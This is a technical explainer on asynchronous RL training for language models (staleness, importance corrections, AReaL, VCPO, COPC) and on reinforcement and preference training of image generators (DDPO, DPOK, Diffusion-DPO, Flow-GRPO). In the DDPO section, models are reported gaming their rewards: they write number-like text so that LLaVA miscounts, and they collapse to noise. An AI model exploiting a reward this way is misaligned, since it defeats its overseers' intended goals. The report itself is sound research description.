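Suppose a GPU generates eight responses at once, seven of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. It could generate 80,000 tokens in the time the long response takes, but it generates only 17,000, so 79% of its capacity goes unused. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the wait for the long response, because each of its tokens depends on the ones before. Dropping long responses would shorten it, but they often belong to the hardest problems, and training without them would favour short answers.

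Generation and training also work best with different software. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the generation library vLLM was 12 times faster than a popular training library at generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping both programs' copies of a large model on the same GPU takes a lot of memory, so it is convenient to give each program its own GPUs. In a synchronous system, one group of GPUs then sits idle while the other works.

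### Sending rollouts instead of gradients

A3C's workers computed gradients and applied them to the shared weights. Today's systems are closer to IMPALA, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) developed at DeepMind for games and simulated mazes. IMPALA's actors only play and send a central learner their states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities they gave to each action. The learner computes the gradients on a GPU.

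For language models, sending responses instead of gradients greatly reduces the data that workers have to send back. A gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB in 16-bit format, while a 10,000-token response takes about 80 KB if each token and its log-probability use four bytes each. The generating GPUs still need regular copies of the new weights. The learner can also compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability when a worker generated it, and correct for the difference. It can't do this with a gradient from an A3C worker, because the gradient doesn't contain those probabilities.

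IMPALA's correction, V-trace, changes the critic's targets. With ρ_j as the probability ratio at step j and δ_j as the critic's one-step error, the target for state s_t is

v_t = V(s_t) + Σ_{j≥t} γ^(j−t) (c_t … c_{j−1}) w_j δ_j

w_j = min(w̄, ρ_j), c_j = min(c̄, ρ_j)

The weight w also multiplies the policy's gradient at each step. Without the caps w̄ and c̄, the product of ratios could grow very quickly. Three ratios of 3 multiply to 27, so one unusual game could dominate an update. The cap w̄ introduces some bias, because it makes the critic learn the values of a policy somewhere between the actor's and the learner's. The cap c̄ affects only how fast the critic learns these values.

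On one machine without a GPU, IMPALA processed 17,000 and 20,500 frames per second on two tasks, compared with 6,500 and 9,000 for A3C. With 500 processors and a GPU, it reached 250,000 frames per second.

### How much staleness can RLHF tolerate?

Noukhovitch and colleagues brought this design to preference training. They first measured the harm from staleness alone, using 410-million-parameter Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches of 512 summaries and was then updated once on each mini-batch. Training is fully on-policy when N = 1, but when N = 64 the last update uses summaries from a policy 63 updates old. A 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model scored the results.

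PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N grew. RLOO also deteriorated. Online DPO, which here used two fresh responses per post, was the most robust and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses was not robust, so sampling two responses doesn't explain online DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the good and bad responses is what helps.

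For PPO, staleness mainly slowed training. Every value of N gave about the same win rate at a given distance from the starting model, but runs with a large N hadn't moved as far by the end. Staleness did less harm to larger policies, but using a larger reward model didn't change its effect.

The researchers then ran online DPO asynchronously, with the policy always training on responses from one step earlier:

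| Task and model | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Time saved | Synchronous score | Asynchronous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | 230 | 142 | 38% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Rho-1B | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 41% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The chatbot's score is its win rate against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The paper describes the mathematics run as 68% faster, which is a comparison of speeds. By the same measure, the chatbot run was 62% faster, so the two gains are similar.

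The chatbot result is good evidence that a one-step lag does little harm. It is weaker evidence about the time saved, because the synchronous version left the generating GPU idle during training, and Noukhovitch and colleagues say that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat their set-up. They also didn't run PPO asynchronously at this scale.

Another option is an objective designed for off-policy data. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, report that such an objective gave speed-ups of four times or more on mathematics, preference training and automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave). Their models ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters.

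### AReaL: a limit on staleness and a newer clipping anchor

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed the batch barrier altogether. The generating GPUs never wait, and the trainer updates the policy as soon as it has a full batch. When new weights arrive, the generating GPUs pause unfinished responses, reprocess the text so far with the new weights, and continue, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

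A simple rule limits how far generation can run ahead. The system starts a new response only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N counts all responses started so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the number of updates made, and η is the maximum staleness. Suppose B = 512 and η = 4. After ten updates, the system can have started up to 15 × 512 = 7,680 responses. The trainer has used 5,120 of them, which leaves one batch for the next update and four more in reserve. Setting η = 0 makes the system synchronous.

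Staleness also interferes with PPO's clipping. Suppose a good token had probability 0.20 when the policy generated it, and other updates have raised that probability to 0.30 by the time its batch reaches the trainer. The ratio is already 1.5, beyond the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. Clipping keeps the policy close to an old version that may be worse than the current one.

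AReaL therefore uses three policies where PPO uses two: π_behav wrote the token, π_prox is the policy just before the current training step, and π is the policy in training. The objective for each token is

(π_prox / π_behav) × min( uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with u = π / π_prox

In the example, u starts at 1, so the token's probability can rise from 0.30 to 0.36 before clipping applies. The first factor, 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, corrects for the token's lower probability under the old policy. This correction uses each token's probability under the model version that generated it, so a response can span several versions. Computing π_prox takes one extra pass through each batch.

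Fu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy after 250 training steps with ordinary PPO and with the separate anchor:

| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, separate anchor | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, separate anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
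| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the separate anchor, a staleness of up to 8 barely reduced accuracy. With no limit on staleness, accuracy fell even with the correction, so both the limit and the correction are useful. However, each setting had only one run. Oddly, ordinary PPO did much worse at a staleness of 4 than at 8, so the run at 4 may have gone wrong. The experiment also changed the importance weights and the clipping anchor together. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that clipping matters much more than importance weights in GRPO, so the new anchor may account for most of the benefit.

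AReaL's largest speed-up was with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which it trained in 14.8 hours. Its own synchronous version took 41.0 hours, 2.77 times as long. AReaL was also 2.3 times as fast as verl, a widely used synchronous system. For a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote code, AReaL was 1.6 times as fast as its synchronous version, with almost the same accuracy (61.0% and 61.2%). These tasks allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The advantage can be smaller with shorter responses, so preference training, which often uses them, may gain less.

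### Where rollouts grow old

Reprocessing the text after every interruption takes a lot of computation when responses are long. DORA instead keeps several versions of the policy running at once, so each response finishes under the version that started it. The oldest version must finish all its responses before the window of versions can move forward, which limits staleness. On public benchmarks, DORA raised overall throughput by up to 2.12 times compared with synchronous training, and Meituan used it to train a 560-billion-parameter model. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has each generating machine finish its current mini-batch before it loads new weights.

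Rollouts also age while they wait for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of the model generates an entire response, and the trainer has reached version 13 when the response is finished and version 18 when it enters training. Its staleness is 8 versions, 3 from generation and 5 from waiting. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, point out that the waiting is avoidable. Generating responses faster than the trainer can use them lengthens the queue without speeding up training.

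Their method, PACE, discards some finished responses when the queue exceeds a target size. Discarding the oldest would remove too many hard problems, because these tend to need long responses, which take longest to generate. PACE therefore counts a response's waiting time in full but gives its generation time less weight if newer versions of the policy still assign similar probabilities to the text. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. The researchers also found that allowing more staleness slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was 8. This is compatible with AReaL's results, which measure accuracy at the end of training.

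### Staleness hidden in the software

Rollouts can be off-policy even when they come from the current weights. The generation and training programs use different low-level code, add numbers in different orders and may round them differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that one program could give a token a probability of 1 while the other gave it 0. Such cases are rare, and according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference in a batch is small, though the largest can reach 1.0.

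Training code can easily hide this mismatch. Suppose the generation program gave a token probability 0.20, the training program gives it 0.24 with the same weights, and later updates raise this to 0.27. The full correction is

0.27 / 0.20 = (0.24 / 0.20) × (0.27 / 0.24) = 1.2 × 1.125 = 1.35

Many systems recompute the old probability with the training program. PPO's ratio is then only 1.125, which omits the factor of 1.2. *QaRL* (2026) keeps the two factors separate, so PPO can clip the factor of 1.125 without changing the factor of 1.2. AReaL's objective can also handle both problems if π_behav is the probability that the generation program recorded, and verl offers a similar scheme with three policies.

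The first factor can be extremely large when the generation program gives a token a tiny probability. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper by Yao's group, therefore caps it, as IMPALA does with its ratios, and reports that this makes training more stable. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an error remains even with a cap, because each token's weight corrects for the probability of choosing that token but not for the probability of generating the text before it.

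Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including code that gives identical results in both programs and the 16-bit format FP16, which rounds less coarsely than the more common bfloat16. In mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can also reuse the experts chosen during generation.

### Lower learning rates can postpone collapse

The harm from stale rollouts depends on how far the policy has moved, and not just on how many updates it has made. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, using plain GRPO without any correction for staleness. The generating GPUs received new weights every S updates. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed, and both models gave the same results:

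| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S. This makes sense because the optimiser's step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so S times the learning rate measures how far the policy can move before the generating GPUs catch up.

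Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before collapse, whatever the value of S. With S = 32, cutting the rate to a tenth delayed collapse from update 32 to update 320. A slightly lower rate, 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, was stable for about 1,400 updates. A run can therefore improve for hundreds of updates before it collapses, so a short test at a low learning rate may be misleading.

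Song and colleagues suggest that stale gradients can reinforce the policy's recent direction of movement, so that the policy drifts at a steady speed until the old rollouts no longer provide useful gradients. This explanation relies on assumptions about the optimiser that they did not prove. The agreement in the table is exact partly because they could detect a collapse only when the generating GPUs received new weights. They ran most settings only once. With Qwen3-8B, they tested only S = 16, where collapse took twice as long at the same learning rates. The thresholds therefore won't carry over directly to other models, or to PPO with a separate anchor.

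### Adjusting each update to its effective sample size

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, lower the learning rate only when a batch is unreliable. Their method, VCPO, gives each response one weight, the product of its token ratios. Small changes add up quickly. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the weight is 145. A few responses can then dominate the batch. The effective sample size measures this:

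ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 8. If one has a weight of 8 and the other seven have 0.5 each, the ESS is about 2. VCPO multiplies the learning rate by the square root of ESS / B, where B is the batch size, divided by the value of that square root in on-policy training. In this example, it would roughly halve the learning rate. In the researchers' failed runs, the ESS collapsed before the reward did.

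VCPO also caps the weights at 8 in the gradient and replaces the average reward with the baseline that minimises variance:

b = Σ w_i² ‖g_i‖² R_i / Σ w_i² ‖g_i‖²

where g_i is the gradient of response i's log-probability and R_i is its reward. Responses that could move the policy most count most in the baseline.

| Task | Lag in updates | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours |
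|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The headline speed-up of 2.5 times comes from the last row. In that row, VCPO made 220 updates and the synchronous run made 300, so each update was only about 1.8 times as fast. The speed-ups on the other tasks were 1.6 and 1.4 times. VCPO remained stable with a lag of 128 updates, but increasing the lag beyond 10 did not make training any faster. The experiments used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without mixture-of-experts layers, and all the rewards were verifiable.

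### Stale advantages in PPO

The weights discussed so far correct how much each token counts, but the advantage can also be out of date. Suppose a token starts a solution method that the old policy completed correctly 30% of the time and the current policy would complete correctly 70% of the time. If the expected success rate before that token is 50% under both policies, the token's advantage was −0.2 under the old policy but is now +0.2, and changing the token's weight can't correct the sign.

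Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, use PPO's critic to reduce this error. They weight the critic's later one-step errors by clipped probability ratios ρ̄:

A_t = δ_t + Σ_{j>t} (γλ)^(j−t) ρ̄_j δ_j

If the old policy wrote a bad token later in the response and the current policy is half as likely to write it, the resulting error counts half as much, provided the clipping range allows it. The critic's training targets use the same correction. To limit noise, COPC uses one ratio for each error instead of multiplying the ratios along the response, as V-trace does. COPC also leaves a token out of the policy's update if that token's ratio is too far from 1.

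The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems with tools and Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions with a search engine. These are average scores for asynchronous training:

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| AReaL's objective | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The advantage correction added 2.2 points on mathematics and 3.8 on search. COPC remained stable on search, where most of the other methods collapsed late in training, and on mathematics with a staleness of 64. The best strength for the advantage correction depended on how strictly COPC ignored tokens with extreme ratios, so the two settings need tuning together.

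On mathematics, a training step took 411 seconds with synchronous PPO, 237 with asynchronous PPO and 239 with COPC. The 1.7-fold speed-up therefore comes from asynchrony, and COPC adds about 1% to the asynchronous step time. The speed-up is in time per step, so the time needed to reach a given accuracy could improve by more or less than 1.7-fold.

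## How are these methods applied to image generators?

Policy gradients and DPO can both be applied to image generators by treating each step of making an image like a token. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. To train one, developers add known amounts of noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise. The network also receives a text description of each image, so it learns to produce pictures that match a prompt.

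### Denoising as a series of decisions

Two papers from May 2023 describe denoising as a reinforcement learning problem: *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), and *DPOK*, by Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023). The parts correspond as follows:

| | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt, step number and noisy image |
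| Action | Next token | Slightly cleaner image |
| Policy at each step | Probabilities over the vocabulary | Normal distribution around the network's prediction |
| Reward | Score for the finished response | Score for the finished image |

With x_t as the noisy image at step t and c as the prompt, the network predicts a mean μ, and the sampler adds noise with a fixed standard deviation σ_t. The log-probability of a single step is therefore easy to compute:

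log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one pixel, σ_t is 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.58. If an update moves the prediction to 0.52, the squared-error term rises from −0.32 to −0.18, so the probability ratio is e^0.14, or about 1.15.

The probability of the whole image is another matter. Unlike a response, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, a picture can come from countless sequences of noisy images. Its probability is an integral over all of them, which nobody can compute. Policy gradients don't need it. They need only the probabilities of the steps the sampler actually took:

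∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

### DDPO

Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). One version uses REINFORCE, with a single update per batch of 256 images. The other uses probability ratios and PPO's clipped objective, and makes four updates per batch. The PPO version needed a clipping range of only 0.0001, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. Neither version has a critic, and both normalise each reward using a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt.

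They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four rewards, mostly with prompts about animals:

| Goal | How the reward is computed | What the model learned to make |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Smaller JPEG file | Smooth subjects without backgrounds |
| Incompressibility | Larger JPEG file | Sharp edges and fine noise |
| Aesthetic quality | Predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings | Artistic drawings instead of natural-looking images |
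| Match to the prompt | LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes the image, and a program compares the description with the prompt | More accurate but more cartoon-like images |

On the first three, DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight. Reward-weighted regression never caught up, however often it collected new images, so fresher samples don't explain the difference. The PPO-style version of DDPO did slightly better than the REINFORCE version, probably because it made more updates.

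Training on many prompts at once also helped with the hardest ones. The original model never succeeded at the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", so a model trained on that prompt alone would have had almost no reward to learn from. The model improved on it by learning from prompts with other animals and activities.

Models trained with DDPO also exploited their rewards. With enough training for incompressibility, the images became pure noise. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to add text resembling that number to the image, because LLaVA read the text instead of counting the animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The researchers used no KL penalty and instead picked, by hand, the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

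### DPOK and the KL penalty

DPOK adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The KL divergence between the two models' finished images is intractable, for the same reason as the image's probability, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound:

KL(final images) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL(step t) ]

Each term on the right is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by 2σ_t². The bound can be loose because two models might produce the same final images through different intermediate images, and the penalty would still be positive. The training gradient leaves out the effect of early steps on the noisy images that later steps receive. Putting a KL estimate in a language model's loss causes a similar omission.

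The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on human judgements of images. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of four prompts and compared it with reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning on the same number of images. Eight human raters preferred the reinforcement learning models' images for quality and for their match to the prompt. Without the KL penalty, images for the prompt "A green colored rabbit" had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. In another test, the prompt "Four roses" originally produced pictures of whiskey, because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. After training, it produced flowers instead.

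Training also worked with larger sets of prompts. With 183 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed (5.31 to 5.35). These runs also used a trained critic, which raised the final reward further.

Black and colleagues ran DDPO on the same four prompts and beat DPOK's published scores without a KL penalty. They used a single model for all four prompts and a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty is useless. On "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score started to drop within 25,000 scored images, while the model was still training on ImageReward.

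### Backpropagating the reward

Image generators can also be trained without policy gradients. An image consists of continuous values, so the gradient of a neural reward model can pass back through the image and the denoising steps, which is impossible with sampled tokens. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that do this, DRaFT and AlignProp. DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did. But backpropagating through the whole chain takes a lot of memory, and the reward has to be differentiable, which rules out file size and counts of detected objects. A direct gradient also makes it easier to overfit to a flawed reward model.

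### Diffusion-DPO

DPO needs the probability of each finished image under the policy and the reference model, which requires computing the intractable integral. Wallace and colleagues avoided this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, they first write DPO's loss for whole denoising paths, which puts an average over paths inside −log σ. They then move the average outside. Because −log σ is convex, this cannot lower the loss, so the result is an upper bound that they can estimate during training from one random denoising step at a time.

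The denoising paths are still missing, since the dataset has only finished images. Diffusion-DPO approximates the model's own paths by adding noise to each image, as in ordinary diffusion training. Because of this approximation, the final loss isn't strictly a bound.

Let d be the policy's squared error in predicting the added noise, minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The loss for a pair is

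−log σ( −k (d_w − d_l) )

where w and l again mark the preferred and rejected images, and k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The policy has to get better at denoising the preferred image relative to the rejected one. As in text, only the gap counts. If the reference model's error is 0.10 on both images, these two policies have the same loss:

| Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | d_w − d_l |
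|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.03 |

The second policy has become worse at both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports this in practice, finding that the error on preferred images can keep rising while the gap widens and that the pictures drift towards oversaturation or distortion.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 851,000 human comparisons. According to Lamba and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's images were significantly more appealing and closer to the prompts than those of both the original SDXL and a larger version with an extra model for refining details. Training on AI judgements worked about as well as training on human ones.

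The comparisons in Pick-a-Pic matter because its images are often worse than what SDXL already produces, but a pair can still show which of two mediocre images is better. *InPO* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on the dataset made SDXL much worse, while Diffusion-DPO improved it.

### Adding randomness to flow-matching models

Newer image generators mostly use flow matching. Training mixes a real image x_0 with noise x_1,

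x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

and the network learns the velocity v = x_1 − x_0. To generate an image, the sampler starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0. This is deterministic: the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Each step has only one possible outcome, so policy gradients have no probabilities to raise or lower.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct for it:

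x_{t−Δt} = x_t − vΔt − (σ_t² / 2t) n Δt + σ_t √Δt ε

Here n = x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the starting noise, and ε is new random noise. The third term removes some of the old noise to offset the new. In the simplest case, the model can produce only one image, and at t = 0.5 the noise has variance 0.25. With σ_t = 0.7 and Δt = 0.1, the third term shrinks the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.451, which lowers its variance to 0.203. The new noise adds 0.049, for a total of 0.252. The excess over 0.25 vanishes as the steps get smaller. The sampler therefore produces the same range of images as before, but each step is now drawn from a normal distribution, so its probability ratio can be computed.

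The rest of the method is GRPO, with 24 images per prompt and the same advantage for every denoising step of an image. The published formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but *CANDOR* (2026) notes that the code uses the standard deviation of the whole batch. Using the batch's avoids magnifying tiny differences between near-identical images. Liu and colleagues also cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but GRPO only needs to rank them against each other.

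Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter model, on three rewards, including GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons. Image quality, measured separately, scored 4.07 before training.

| Reward | Score before | Score, no KL | Score, with KL | Quality, no KL | Quality, with KL |
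|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Accuracy of written text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The KL penalty barely reduced the reward and prevented most of the loss of image quality and variety. Without the penalty, training on PickScore preserved quality, but the images converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty slowed training, but its effect was not equivalent to stopping training early, whereas the two were equivalent in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models.

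Part of the gain on GenEval is specific to that benchmark, because the training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts. Still, after training on scenes with two to four objects, the model's accuracy on scenes with five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On a broader benchmark, the model got much better at spatial relations and slightly worse at texture.

### Results since Flow-GRPO

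DanceGRPO, also from 2025, applies GRPO to video as well as images. Lamba and colleagues say it trains stably at a scale where DDPO and DPOK can become unstable. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TempFlow-GRPO, which assigns credit differently across the denoising steps, reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 in 5,600 for Flow-GRPO.

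Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, drop policy gradients but keep the fresh samples and the reward. They convert each image's reward into a number r between 0 and 1, add noise to the image, and minimise

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the correct velocity. In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the policy's prediction and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old policy's prediction. Good images pull the policy towards them, and bad ones push it away. The method needs no step probabilities, so any sampler will do, including a deterministic one. The bad images turned out to be essential: without them, the reward collapsed almost at once.

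Zheng and colleagues compared their model, trained on five rewards, with Flow-GRPO models trained on one reward each:

| Model | GenEval | Written text | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Flow-GRPO on written text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

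Training on PickScore alone lowered the model's GenEval score, so a high score on one reward is little evidence of a high score on the others. On single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO and reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 steps. The paper's headline gain, from 0.24 to 0.98, is inflated because the starting score was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, the same model starts at 0.63.

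### Did image generation return to reinforcement learning?

PPO was never the standard method for image generators for long, because the online methods DDPO and DPOK appeared in the same month as DPO, and Diffusion-DPO followed within the year. Critics, the learned value functions used in PPO and A3C, were never standard either. By 2024, DPO was the basis for strong open models such as Stable Diffusion 3, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). Online reinforcement learning partly returned in 2025 with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

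The best evidence for the return comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared several methods using the same reward and the same number of images per prompt, changing only the update. Flow-GRPO performed best by a wide margin, and online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. However, DPO was at a disadvantage because it learned from only the best and worst of the 24 images in each group.

Generating new samples during training also helps methods that don't use policy gradients. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO on an older Stable Diffusion model. The online DPO model's images won 60% to 83% of comparisons with the original model's, depending on the automatic judge.

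Offline training remains popular. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) says most work on aligning diffusion models focuses on DPO. As with language models, the appeal of offline methods is their efficiency, according to *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026).
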